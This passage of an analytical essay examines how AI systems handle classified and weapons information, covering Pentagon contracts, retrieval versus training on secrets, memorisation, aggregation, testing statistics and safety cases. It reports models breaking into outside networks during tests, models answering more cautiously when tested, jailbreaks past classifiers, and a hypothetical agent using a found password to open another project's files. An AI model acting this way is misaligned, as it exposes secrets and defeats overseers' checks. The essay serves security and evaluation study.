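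The episode also shows an advantage of keeping secrets out of a model's weights. As far as is publicly known, Claude had read the military's secret documents but had not been trained on them. The department could therefore connect a new model to the same documents. If it had trained Claude on them, it would have had to train each replacement on them too, and destroy or guard the old weights.

Tight restrictions can also push people toward less secure tools. One US official told Vincent that Claude, on a personal subscription at home, did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official was complaining about GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work, and didn't suggest that anyone had taken secrets home. But the larger that gap is, the more tempting it becomes to paste a sensitive paragraph into the better tool, where the government's access controls don't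 apply.

### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

The Pentagon asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates", according to a heavily redacted contract document that The Intercept, an investigative news site, obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, describes the contract as an expanded version of a 2025 deal worth up to $200 million. The request is unsurprising, because a chatbot trained to refuse questions about explosives would frustrate an engineer who designs warheads.

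OpenAI denies agreeing to the wording. Nate Evans, a spokesperson, said the document seemed to be an early draft from the department, that OpenAI had rejected the phrase, and that the signed contract doesn't contain it. The Pentagon also says the document was a draft.

Some evidence counts against the denial. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. A separate document that both sides signed on 6 February indicates that OpenAI accepted an expanded contract with the same version number. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that the document with the phrase was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to investigate.

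The lawyer could easily have been wrong about one version of a long contract, and two versions can share a number while the parties negotiate. Both accounts say the Pentagon wanted the clause, but the released documents don't settle whether OpenAI agreed to it. An unredacted copy of the signed contract probably would. OpenAI's public statement from late February, that it would not supply models with the "guardrails off", doesn't settle it either, because a model can refuse very little and still run behind classifiers.

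A model that rarely refuses requests needs other safeguards to protect sensitive weapons information. On a public chatbot, refusals are one of several safeguards. On a classified network, a low refusal rate is reasonable if other software has already checked that the user may see the documents, but dangerous if the agency relies on refusals to keep one project's secrets from another project's staff. A thief who stole the weights of a model that rarely refuses would also have fewer refusals to remove.

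### Two secret projects and one user

Under the need-to-know rule, agencies divide secrets into compartments and admit people only to those their work requires. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst whose company prepares documents for AI systems, said that an analyst who works on Iraq, for example, should not read reports from secret sources on Chinese military technology. If every analyst's AI assistant had access to all of the agency's information, Raymond said, compartments would no longer serve a purpose.

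Retrieval can keep classified compartments separate, because the software can limit each user's search to documents they are allowed to read. German reports that these systems often erase the questions and answers when a session ends.

Suppose an agency has two secret projects, Amber and Cobalt, and an engineer named Lee is cleared only for Amber. With retrieval, the software checks Lee's permissions before it searches for documents to give the model. The model receives no Cobalt documents for Lee's question, so Lee cannot extract their contents by rewording it.

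Now suppose the agency trains a model on all 20,000 documents. Training adjusts the same weights in response to both projects, so no part of the model is labeled "Cobalt" for software to withhold from Lee, and the agency can only give Lee the whole model or none of it.

| Situation | Retrieval | Training on both projects |
|---|---|---|
| Lee asks about Cobalt | The search finds nothing | The model has to refuse, and may fail to |
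| Lee asks about Amber, and Cobalt's results would help | The answer uses only Amber documents | The answer may draw on Cobalt without mentioning it |
| Lee leaves Amber | An administrator removes one permission | Lee has to lose access to the whole model |
| The agency withdraws a document | Staff delete it from the library | Staff have to retrain the model to be sure it is gone |
| Someone investigates a leak | Records, if the agency kept them, show which documents the answer used | Records show the answer but not its origin |

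The worst case may be when Lee asks an innocent question about Amber. If Cobalt's engineers discovered that a certain seal fails in cold weather, the trained model might advise Lee against using that seal. Lee wouldn't know that the advice came from a secret test and might repeat it to a supplier. A classifier that looked for the name "Cobalt" would also miss the leak.

Even a small failure rate could cause daily leaks without anyone attacking the model. If 2,000 people cleared for Amber but not Cobalt each asked ten questions a day that touched on Cobalt, and the model withheld the Cobalt information 99.9% of the time, it would still leak about 20 times a day.

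Retrieval can also expose documents that staff have mislabeled. If staff gave one Cobalt document in 1,000 the wrong label, Lee could reach ten of them. Staff can correct a label and, if the system has kept its records, find out who saw the document in the meantime. Erasing every session makes old questions and answers harder to steal, but also destroys the evidence an investigator would need. An agency could keep a protected list of the documents used in each answer and erase the rest of the session.

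Agencies have reason to want more than retrieval. A search supplies only some passages at a time, and it can miss a report that uses unfamiliar words for the same thing. A model trained on years of reports might recognise the jargon and find patterns that no single search would. Emily Harding of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a former CIA analyst, called this "kind of a Catch-22", because a model that has learned enough to be useful would also contain too much sensitive information.

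### The plan to train on classified data

In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing whether to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. The Decoder reported that models on the Pentagon's networks had until then been allowed to read such data but not learn from it. The training material could include surveillance reports and battlefield assessments, which are mostly intelligence rather than weapon designs. But the same problem would arise if the Department of Energy trained a model on nuclear weapons data, as it has considered.

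The training would take place in a data centre approved for classified work. The Pentagon would own the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with the right clearance, according to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*. The department intended to test the models with unclassified data before using classified data.

Aalok Mehta, who used to lead AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, thinks the information is unlikely to reach the public, because the trained models would be separate copies for military use. Mehta sees a harder problem inside the department, where a model shared by many units could give people information they are not cleared to see.

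Mehta is right that keeping information separate between users of the same model is harder than securing the network around it. Locked buildings, separate cables and searches at the door protect a trained model as well as they protect paper files, but they don't stop the model from giving one user information that only another is permitted to see.

The two kinds of leak are connected, however, because an insider who sees too much can take it outside. Jack Teixeira, an airman who maintained computer systems at a base in Massachusetts, posted hundreds of classified documents in online chat groups in 2022 and 2023. Teixeira had a Top Secret clearance but didn't need most of that information for his job. A model that used information from every compartment to answer anyone's questions would give someone like him much more to take, already sorted and summarised.

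No public announcement appears to confirm that the training has begun. The May 2026 agreements cover deploying AI on classified networks, and the announcement didn't mention training on the data there. In April a Pentagon official told German that the department wanted AI tools at all classification levels but declined to answer questions about their design.

Biddle (2026) reports in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that the Pentagon's 2025 contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI provide for data to flow in both directions between the department and each company. The data could be anything from error reports to training material, so these terms are weak evidence that the companies have received secrets to train on. The department could say whether any model has trained on classified data without revealing what the data were.

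### How much a model memorises

How dangerous a trained model is depends partly on how much of its training data it has memorised. Most of the good evidence on memorisation comes from copyright disputes. Books are useful for measuring it because researchers can compare a model's output with the original word for word.

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), A. Feder Cooper and colleagues gave each model a short passage from a book and calculated how likely it was to continue with the exact words that follow. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 42% of the first Harry Potter novel, meaning it would reproduce a 50-token passage from those parts more than half the time. But the larger models had not memorised most of the books in the study, even in part.

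In January 2026 Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues reported similar results for commercial chatbots in *Extracting books from production language models*. They recovered 76.8% of the same novel almost word for word from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from xAI's Grok 3, without having to bypass any refusals. They recovered 95.8% of one book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after bypassing its refusals. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 stopped after 4%. The settings differed between models, so the figures aren't a fair ranking, but they show that an output safeguard can hide memorised text without removing it.

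Those four models date from 2025, and their makers have since released newer ones. The studies also don't show that a model trained on a secret report would recite it. Copies and quotations of a famous novel appear all over the internet, and models memorise repeated text much more readily than text that appears only once in their training data. German overstates the risk in writing that the right prompt could reveal the contents of any confidential file used in training, since a model probably could not reproduce most files in full.

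The results are more worrying for military documents because reports get forwarded, summarised and pasted into other reports, so an important secret may appear in hundreds of documents. Developers who adapt a finished model to a small specialised collection also often train on it several times, which has much the same effect as duplicating the documents.

Exact wording matters less for secrets than for copyright. Copyright gives a novelist little protection if a model reproduces only the plot, but revealing a submarine's destination in any wording leaks the secret. Tests for copied passages therefore underestimate the risk. An agency would need to question a model trained on classified documents about facts from each compartment in many different ways, and compare its answers with those of a model that was not trained on them. Only people cleared for every compartment could grade the results.

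### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy is to train a separate model for each compartment. Lee would then use only the Amber model, which would contain no information about Cobalt. This works as well as keeping the documents in separate libraries, if staff sort the training documents correctly.

If an agency trains a separate model for each compartment, nobody gets a model that connects information across compartments, even if they are cleared for several. The agency could instead train a model for each combination of compartments, but ten compartments allow 1,023 combinations. Although few of those would have any users, an agency with hundreds of compartments could still need a very large number of models. It would have to retrain them all whenever it changed supplier, and a small compartment might not have enough documents to teach a model much.

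A model with removable parts might spare an agency from training a separate model for every combination of clearances. FlexOlmo, a 2025 research model from the Allen Institute for AI, combines parts that different organisations can train separately on their own data. An operator can leave out any part when the model runs, so in principle an agency could switch on only the parts that match a user's clearances. But the institute designed the method for data owners who want to be able to withdraw their data, and an agency would have to test whether it withstands spies before relying on it.

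Differential privacy directly limits memorisation by adding carefully measured noise during training, so that no single piece of text can have much effect on the finished model. Google used it to train VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model, in 2025 and found no detectable memorisation. The model was about as capable as ordinary models from five years earlier, which is a serious drawback for an analyst.

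The guarantee is also limited because it protects each passage of 1,024 tokens separately. Google pointed out that the model could still learn a fact that appears in many passages, as an agency's most important secrets are likely to. Noise would protect a detail from one informant's report much better than it would protect the existence of a major weapons project.

An agency could also train the model on widely shared material, such as military jargon, report formats and general doctrine, and leave the compartmented secrets in a library. Everyone who used the model would still have to be cleared for everything it had learned, but it is much easier to clear people for jargon than for the names of informants. The model would miss some patterns that one also trained on the secrets might find, but this approach answers most of Mehta's objection.

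### Secrets made from less secret documents

Retrieval checks permissions for each document, but several documents together can reveal more than any one alone. For example, a memo might cancel all leave at a base for the second week of May, a purchase order might request 600 sets of Arctic clothing, and a port record might list extra fuel booked for the same week. Thousands of people are allowed to read each of these routine documents, but together they suggest where a force is going and when, which could be a closely guarded secret.

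The 2009 presidential order on classification lets officials classify a collection of unclassified facts if the combination reveals something that the individual facts do not. Officials call this aggregation, or classification by compilation. The rule is hard to apply in advance because 1,000 documents form nearly 500,000 pairs and more than 166 million groups of three. Officials have relied in part on few people having time to read so much and notice connections between documents.

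A language model removes some of that protection. If a user asked what is unusual about the base's plans for May, the software might find all three papers, correctly confirm that the user is allowed to read each one, and pass them to the model. The model's answer would be more secret than any of the papers the software had approved. Howard Morland did something similar by hand when he worked out the design of the hydrogen bomb, but the documents on a classified network are much closer to the secret to begin with.

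An agency can have a second model check each answer before the user sees it. But the checker can recognise that an answer reveals a secret Arctic plan only if it has been given information that the plan exists. It would then hold the agency's most sensitive secrets, a problem shared by any classifier that is trained on what it has to block. A less hazardous method is to flag answers that draw on an unusually wide range of sources, such as documents from ten unrelated offices, and send them to a person with a higher clearance, although this would miss a secret that can be pieced together from only three documents.

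The Pentagon plans to use AI to decide how information should be classified. In a memo of 5 October 2026, the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered a small trial of the Automated Classification Management Environment, a set of AI tools that the Air Force developed. The trial is due within six months. If it succeeds, the system is to become the department's single authoritative reference for original classification decisions, according to Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*. Specially authorised officials make those decisions now.

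The department has good reason to want help. Hundreds of officials can classify information, and they use old software that contributes to frequent errors and too much secrecy. There is also a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. At two minutes a page, reading them once would take nearly 4.7 million hours, or more than 2,300 years of full-time work for one person.

Across 140 million pages, a system that marked one page in 1,000 too low would leave 140,000 with too little protection. People make mistakes too, but different people make different ones, while a model that misunderstands a rule will probably misapply it to every page on the subject. An adversary who noticed the pattern would know where to look for underprotected pages.

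Josh Wallin, who studies military AI at the Center for a New American Security, agreed with Feinberg that overclassification is a problem. He told Lawrence that most of the information is probably not sensitive enough for a mistake to matter much. Wallin worried that errors could happen faster, that allies with weaker security might receive information sooner, and that an adversary could piece together a secret from documents released separately.

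Aggregation is a particularly difficult problem for a tool like this one. A model that judged each page by itself would approve the leave memo, the clothing order and the fuel booking. To recognize a dangerous combination, the model would have to compare each page with what the department had already released and what the department still wanted to hide. That might make it better than any human reviewer at noticing such combinations, but it would also require giving one system access to many compartments, which need-to-know rules exist to prevent.

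The safest use would be to let the system suggest a marking and have an official approve any reduction in secrecy. If the system then suggested too high a marking, the error would do little harm and be easy to correct. But overclassification is one of the main problems the department wants to fix, so it has an incentive to let the system lower markings as well. The Pentagon did not immediately answer questions about which models the trial would use.

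### Agents and the walls of a network

A chatbot that only writes answers can disclose a secret to the person who asked. An AI agent can also open files, run programs and send messages, so it has more ways to move information. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' computer networks during tests. AI Now Institute's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, an excerpt from Biddle's article, reports that Heidy Khlaaf called this "a very concerning development" and questioned whether such companies were fit to help the Pentagon build safeguards.

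These incidents show that an agent will not always stay where its developer meant it to, and those developers know more about their own models than the Pentagon does. The incidents are a poor guide to how often an analyst's assistant would behave this way, because tests can give a model tools, freedom and goals that an office system would not.

A classified network is better isolated than most test environments. A model that escapes its test environment and finds an internet connection can reach companies anywhere in the world, but a model that escapes its software on an isolated network has no connection to the outside. The isolation is never perfect, because people have to bring in software updates and new documents and take out finished reports. An agent could, with or without intending to deceive, put a secret in a report that someone later approves for a less protected network. These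 transfers need checks that do not depend on the agent's own account of what it has done.

The barriers between compartments are weaker. Amber and Cobalt may share a network, separated only by passwords, permissions and software keys. Companies use the same kinds of barrier, and the models in the 2026 incidents got through some of them. An agent on a military network could do this without hostile aims. If asked to finish an Amber report that lacked a figure, it might find a badly protected password, use it to open a Cobalt file and copy the figure into the report.

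An agency can limit the damage an AI agent could do by giving it no permissions beyond those of the person it works for, and by enforcing them in software the agent can't change. That gets harder when an agent works for a group. If Lee is cleared for project Amber, a colleague for project Cobalt and their manager for both, an agent with all their permissions could put Cobalt material in a summary that Lee reads. An agent with only the permissions all three share couldn't open either project's files. The agency would have to run a separate agent for each person and let the manager decide what to pass on.

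Khlaaf also objected to contract clauses under which the AI companies forecast the risks of their own future models for the Pentagon. She wants independent assessment, because a company that reports on its own product has a conflict of interest. Her objection is stronger for classified networks, since outside researchers can't test a system they can't access. The Pentagon has reason to ask the companies, which know things about their models that nobody else does. But it could also ask testers with security clearances, who work for neither the supplier nor the office that bought the system, to try to move a harmless marked document from one compartment to another.

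## What evidence would show that handling is safe

A company or agency that calls its AI system safe with weapons information may mean any of five things, and each needs different evidence. A system can be safe in one of these senses but not in another.

| Claim | What would support it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The information is not in the model | The model learns the subject as slowly as a model that never met it | It answers correctly, or recovers the knowledge after a little training |
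| Nobody can extract the information | Skilled attackers fail, although they succeeded on an unprotected copy | One method that works repeatedly |
| Only authorised people can reach it | Testers with ordinary accounts cannot reach documents outside their permissions | One person learns something they had no right to see |
| What leaks gives little uplift | In a large, realistic trial, people with the model do no better than people with only the internet | They do clearly better |
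| The operator notices failures in time | Staff catch most unannounced test violations before a real offender could have used the answers | Outsiders or victims discover a failure first |

Defenders do not have to establish all five claims. If the information is in neither the model nor any document it can read, no one can extract it, and if leaked answers would not help anyone build a weapon, extraction does little harm. The choice of claims depends on the case. For an open-weight model, defenders have to show that the knowledge is missing or that it would not help much.

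There is already strong evidence that people can extract dangerous help from public chatbots. In November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, reported that its staff had obtained workable plans for terrorist attacks from four leading chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok), according to *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026). The plans included bombings in US cities and strikes on the electrical grid, which require much less specialised knowledge than a biological weapon. Tech Against Terrorism found that three in five models failed its terrorism safety test, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026). Neither finding settles whether chatbots provide uplift, because a viable plan from a chatbot may be no better than one from a search engine.

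A company that claims to notice failures should show that it notices them in time to prevent harm. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) describes how nuclear sites combine alarms with barriers that slow intruders down until guards can respond. A chatbot answers in seconds, so any delay has to come from the steps the user must still take to cause harm. Investigators may have months to stop a missile programme but only hours to stop a poisoning. A company that publishes how many accounts it banned should therefore also publish how long those accounts were active before the ban.

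### Why a test that finds nothing proves little

If testers question a model about nuclear weapons for a month and obtain nothing sensitive, the safeguards may have worked, or the model may never have learned anything sensitive, as Khlaaf argued about the tests of Claude. In the second case, the result provides no evidence about the safeguards, and it is reassuring only until someone gives the model a sensitive document.

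The testers may also have lacked skill. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that models working alone often scored higher than novices using them. The novices were not drawing out the models' full abilities, and testers can fall short in the same way.

A model may also behave differently when it is being tested. Leading models can often tell an artificial question from ordinary use, and a model that answers more cautiously when a question looks like a test will seem safer than it is. Testers can reduce this problem by copying the style of real conversations or by checking a sample of real ones.

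A clean result, in which testers fail to extract a secret from a model, is stronger evidence of safety when the testers are more skilled. Suppose a model seems, before the test, to have a 50% chance of giving up a secret. If the testers would find an available secret only 30% of the time, a clean result lowers that probability to 41%. If they would find it 95% of the time, the probability falls to about 5%. Reports of safety tests rarely include an estimate of this success rate, so readers usually cannot tell how much a clean result should reassure them.

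### The rule of three

Even excellent testers can make only so many attempts. If a system fails with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance that it survives *n* attempts without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. By the usual convention, a clean result rules out any value of *p* that would have produced it less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> equal to 0.05 gives, for small *p*,

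*p* ≈ 3/*n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

A system that gets through 3,000 test attempts without failing could still fail 0.1% of the time, or 1,000 times in a million similar requests. To rule out a failure rate above one in a million, testers would need about three million attempts without a failure.

Whether a 0.1% rate is acceptable depends on how many people ask. If 500 people a year each asked a chatbot ten dangerous questions, that rate would mean about five dangerous answers a year. For the agency with the Amber and Cobalt projects, the same rate meant about 20 leaks a day.

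The rule of three assumes that attempts are independent. This is roughly true of accidental leaks but not of deliberate attacks, because attackers learn from each refusal, copy one another and repeat whatever works. In Anthropic's public contest, the filter held for five days and then four people beat it within the next two days, so an estimate made with the rule on the fifth evening would have been badly misleading.

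Attempts by the same testers also tend to resemble one another. If 3,000 prompts are variations on 30 ideas, a test with no failures is closer to 30 independent trials than to 3,000. By the rule of three, up to about 10% of such ideas might still work, and an attacker who found one could use it repeatedly.

A better measure of resistance to attack is how many hours skilled people needed before their first success, and how much they spent. Anthropic's newer classifiers withstood about 1,700 hours of attempts without a universal jailbreak. Even if breakthroughs came at a constant rate, which is a generous assumption, that result would still be consistent with one every 570 hours or so, about 14 weeks of full-time work for one person. That much work would stop most people who act on impulse, but not a militia or a government.

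### What uplift trials have found

Leaked answers matter only if people can use them, and uplift trials measure how well they can. In most public trials, experts have graded written plans or answers, as in the study of 527 novices. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial held in a laboratory, which took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025.

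The team recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and 76 to work without them. Both groups could use the internet. The models were the best that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered at the time, with the safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks, each participant had up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, working alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and chose their own materials from a list that included useless ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

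On the main measure, four of the 77 participants in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). Neither this difference nor the difference on any individual task was statistically significant. The largest gap in favour of AI was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. That gap was larger and statistically significant among participants who attended nearly all the sessions.

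The results for partial progress were more favourable to AI. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, the share of participants who reached the step was higher in the AI group. After the trial, they pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI would make a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62 times.

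Defenders can fairly cite this trial as evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not give beginners a virologist's skills, but it is much weaker evidence that the models made no difference. The team had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it, and the actual rates were so low that a handful of people determined the main result. The team calculated that the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. To have a good chance of detecting that effect at these success rates, a trial would need roughly 300 people in each group, four times as many as this one had.

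Some conditions in the trial were easier than in a real attempt, and others were harder. Participants did not have to obtain materials or build a laboratory, which would stop many real attackers, and they did the tasks separately instead of completing one continuous project. But they could not study at home, they worked alone and they had only eight weeks. The trial also measured the average effect on volunteers, whereas the danger comes from unusually determined people, and a small average effect could hide a larger one among them. The team found no subgroups that gained more from AI, but the numbers allowed it to check only for the cell-growing task.

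Zhang and colleagues got a very different result when they tested novices on biology tasks done entirely at a computer. Across eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (plausible range 2.63 to 6.87). Experts had also taken four of the sets without AI, and the novices with AI beat them on three.

An obvious explanation for the contrast is tacit knowledge, skill that people acquire by practice and find hard to put into words. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests they needed to watch someone do the work. If this were the whole explanation, better models would help only a little, and the defenders' claim about uplift would be fairly secure.

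It is probably not the whole explanation. SecureBio and RAND, a research organisation, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) report in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that the models often gave wrong advice. Hong and colleagues had also noticed that the models frequently recommended the wrong materials in the DNA task. Models from 2026 give the right advice more often, so some novices in 2025 may have failed because of errors that newer models no longer make.

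This reanalysis is the closest evidence on current models, but it measures only the quality of the models' advice, not what people do with it. A novice still has to ask the right question, believe the correct answer and carry it out by hand. Repeating the laboratory trial with current models and a larger group would provide much stronger evidence. Such trials would have to be repeated, because models change in the months each one takes to run and publish. The summer 2025 trial was published in February 2026, and developers have released several generations of models since.

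The laboratory trial and the computer-based one both concern biology, so they cannot support a claim about chemical weapons, where the practical work is different. They also have no bearing on secrets such as a ship's destination, which an enemy can use without any laboratory skill.

### Planting harmless secrets

Testing with harmless stand-in secrets addresses two of the reasons that finding no leaks proves little. Testers invent facts that exist nowhere else, put them where the real secrets would be, and try to get the model to reveal them. Because the facts are invented, a leak harms nobody, and the model cannot have learned them from another source. The testers also know exactly how many they planted.

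Suppose an agency wants to know whether its AI assistant keeps project Cobalt's information from engineers cleared only for Amber. It could add 200 invented facts to Cobalt's documents and have testers try to extract them from two versions of the assistant, one with permission checks and one without. If the testers recover 180 of the facts from the unprotected version, then the assistant has access to those facts and the testers know how to extract them. If they then recover none from the protected version, the permission checks are probably the main reason those 180 stayed hidden.

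The same test works on a model trained on the documents. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues introduced it in *The Secret Sharer* (2019) by planting random numbers in a model's training text and measuring how strongly the trained model favoured them over other random numbers. An agency could plant some facts once, some ten times and some a hundred times, then ask the model about them in many wordings. Comparing the results would show how many times a real secret could appear in the training documents before it was at risk of leaking.

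Invented facts can't be inferred from anything else, but a real weapon design follows partly from physics the model has already learned. A model might therefore never reveal a planted fact and still work out a real design. This makes invented facts a good test of storage and access but a poor test of inference. Testers can partly address this by using a whole harmless subject instead of isolated facts, as Rathi and Radford did when they filtered out medicine instead of weapons knowledge. The Frontier Model Forum also wants to design nuclear security tests that use no sensitive or classified information, which would let many more people run them.

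### Outside testers with deep access

Some questions can only be answered by testing with real secrets, so the testers need clearances, like those who tested Claude for the National Nuclear Security Administration. But those testers are part of a government that uses AI models and wants more of them, and it has not published the results. Independent testers with clearances would be more convincing, especially if they could at least publish whether the system passed.

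Testers need access to more than the finished chatbot, even if they have clearances, because many of the weak points in earlier cases lie in who may open a file of threat models, whether a training team has used it, or how long an operator keeps its logs. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026), a GovAI paper by Jacob Charnock and colleagues, discusses assessments that examine a company's internal systems and practices as well as its models. An assessor with that access could check whether Anthropic and OpenAI keep their experts' answer keys away from the chatbots, which questioning the chatbots could not establish.

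Giving assessors deep access increases the risk of leaks, since any of them could leak information. A company could limit this risk by letting assessors work on its premises and take out only their conclusions, as scientists would under the proposed rules for hazardous biological data. Without revealing hazardous details, it could then publish how many people took part in each test, for how many hours, with what access, and whether they succeeded on an unprotected version. STREAM, a September 2025 reporting standard that GovAI also lists among its publications, calls for this kind of openness about chemical and biological tests.

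### Safety cases

Test results need an argument connecting them to the conclusion that a system is safe. Engineers in industries such as nuclear power write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. They start with a claim, divide it into smaller ones and attach evidence to each, so that a reviewer can challenge any step.

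For a nuclear licensing tool, the main claim might be that no unauthorised foreigner will obtain controlled reactor designs through it. To support this, the company would have to show that staff have labelled the documents correctly, that the software checks every user's nationality, that nobody at the cloud provider can read the files, and that the tool's reports get the same checks as the documents it read. Idaho National Laboratory's list of risks omits disclosure, and writing down this argument would have exposed that gap.

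The hardest step is usually showing that the safeguards are independent. Nuclear security relies on defence in depth, a series of barriers that an attacker has to overcome separately. Suppose a dangerous request gets past a model's refusals 20% of the time, past a classifier 10% of the time and past account monitoring 5% of the time. If the three fail independently, all three fail for one dangerous request in 1,000. But if whatever defeats the strongest safeguard also defeats the other two, all three fail for one in 20. A company that multiplies the three percentages without testing the safeguards together could therefore underestimate the failure rate by a factor of 50.

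*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, some of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, sets out a safety case for this kind of misuse. In its example, a developer hires people to attack its safeguards, measures how much effort a successful attack takes, and uses this to estimate how many would-be attackers would give up. Effort is a suitable measure for deliberate attacks, but the estimate of how many would give up is still largely a judgement about unknown people.

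A safety case can also be wrong because its writers overlooked a danger, and they normally work for the company that wants approval. It is most useful when someone with access to the evidence is paid to look for flaws. For classified systems, that reviewer needs a security clearance, and the public would see only a summary.

### Reporting failures that hurt nobody

Tests show how a system behaves when people try to break it, and incident reports show what happens in use. US nuclear plants have to report many events that injured no one, so regulators can notice that a type of valve is failing before it causes an accident. AI laws have so far set a higher threshold for reporting. California's list of critical safety incidents mostly covers events in which someone has already been hurt, so if a chatbot gave a usable weapons answer to a person who never acted on it, the incident might go unreported.

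Voluntary reports provide some of the missing evidence. Anthropic's account of the Yemeni missile programme and the five biological projects is the fullest any company has published, and it includes several failures of Anthropic's safeguards. But it omits how many similar requests the safeguards stopped, so readers cannot calculate a failure rate. Voluntary reporting also makes a company that discloses its failures look worse than one that publishes nothing.

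A rule could require every large developer to report each confirmed case in which a model gave serious weapons help, how long the company took to notice, and how many dangerous requests it blocked over the same period. Companies would object that such reports teach attackers which methods work, so the details could go to a regulator in confidence, with only the totals made public. A harder problem is that a company that hardly looks for failures would have few to report. The rule would therefore also have to set a minimum level of checking, for instance by requiring companies to run unannounced test violations and report the share that staff caught.

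### The Belfer Center's predictions

Researchers can also test their views by predicting how a failure will happen. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026), from Harvard's Belfer Center, assumes that an attack has occurred and works backwards to the mistakes by developers, distributors and governments that might have contributed to it. It ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major attack involving cyber, biological or chemical weapons may happen. Its authors include Juelich and the computer scientist Stephen Casper, who also worked on "Deep Ignorance".

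Casper explained the reasoning to Pazzanese (2026) in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*. An attack counts as major if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage, the same thresholds some AI laws use. Casper thinks the likely means are fairly easy to predict, since companies and government institutes already worry mainly about biological, chemical and cyber attacks. He also expects the model involved to be either open-weight or closed with poor safeguards.

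If Casper is right about which kind of model attackers would use, good safeguards on closed models work well enough to drive attackers to other models. A major attack through a closed model with strong safeguards would be evidence against his view and against the case for refusals and classifiers. An attack through an open-weight model would support the argument that developers should filter the training data of such models or not release their weights at all.

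To test the expectation about safeguards, someone independent would have to rate the safeguards of the leading models now and publish the ratings. Otherwise, almost everyone will call the safeguards "poor" after an attack, since they failed. Investigators would also need to find out which model the attackers used and whether it made a difference. That may be impossible if the attackers ran an open-weight model on their own computer and then destroyed the computer.

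Predictions about the first attack also can't be checked until people have died. Until then, they are mainly useful for deciding which safeguards to improve first and for getting people who disagree to explain which other route is more likely.

### Who should have to prove it

If good evidence is this hard to get, the outcome of many disputes will depend on who has to provide it. Critics want developers and agencies to show that their systems are safe, while many defenders think that people who want restrictions should first show that the systems are dangerous.

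A decade without a catastrophe would not show that handling is safe. At 95% confidence, it would rule out only an annual chance of catastrophe above about 26%. The true chance could still be one in ten a year or one in 10,000, and a society would want to treat those two risks very differently. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) calls the habit of judging future risks only by past experience the Lucretius problem, and adds that analysts can't assign probabilities to disasters they have not thought of.

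The burden of proof arguably belongs with the developer. If critics have to prove the danger, the most convincing proof is a disaster, which nobody can undo. The developer also earns the revenue and has nearly all the evidence, since outsiders cannot see the logs, test results or training data. A company that wants to build a nuclear plant already has to show that the plant will be safe.

Opponents of a strict burden of proof argue that nobody can prove a negative, so such a burden amounts to a ban. A ban would hurt people such as vaccine researchers, who benefit from the same knowledge. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* argues that many of the feared threats remain hypothetical and are based more on worst-case speculation than on demonstrated use. It notes that terrorists have historically preferred technology that is cheap, accessible,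 reliable and easy to adapt. A government that demanded proof of safety against every imaginable attack would focus on exotic weapons while terrorists kept using guns and trucks.

The historical point is sound, but it supports the sceptics less than it once did, because chatbots are now cheap, accessible and easy to adapt. Former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, told Juelich that they had begun using AI years ago, and Juelich reports that the group has built it into combat and daily operations. This demonstrates that terrorists use AI, but not that they have used it for a chemical or biological weapon, so the sceptics may still be right about the most severe cases.

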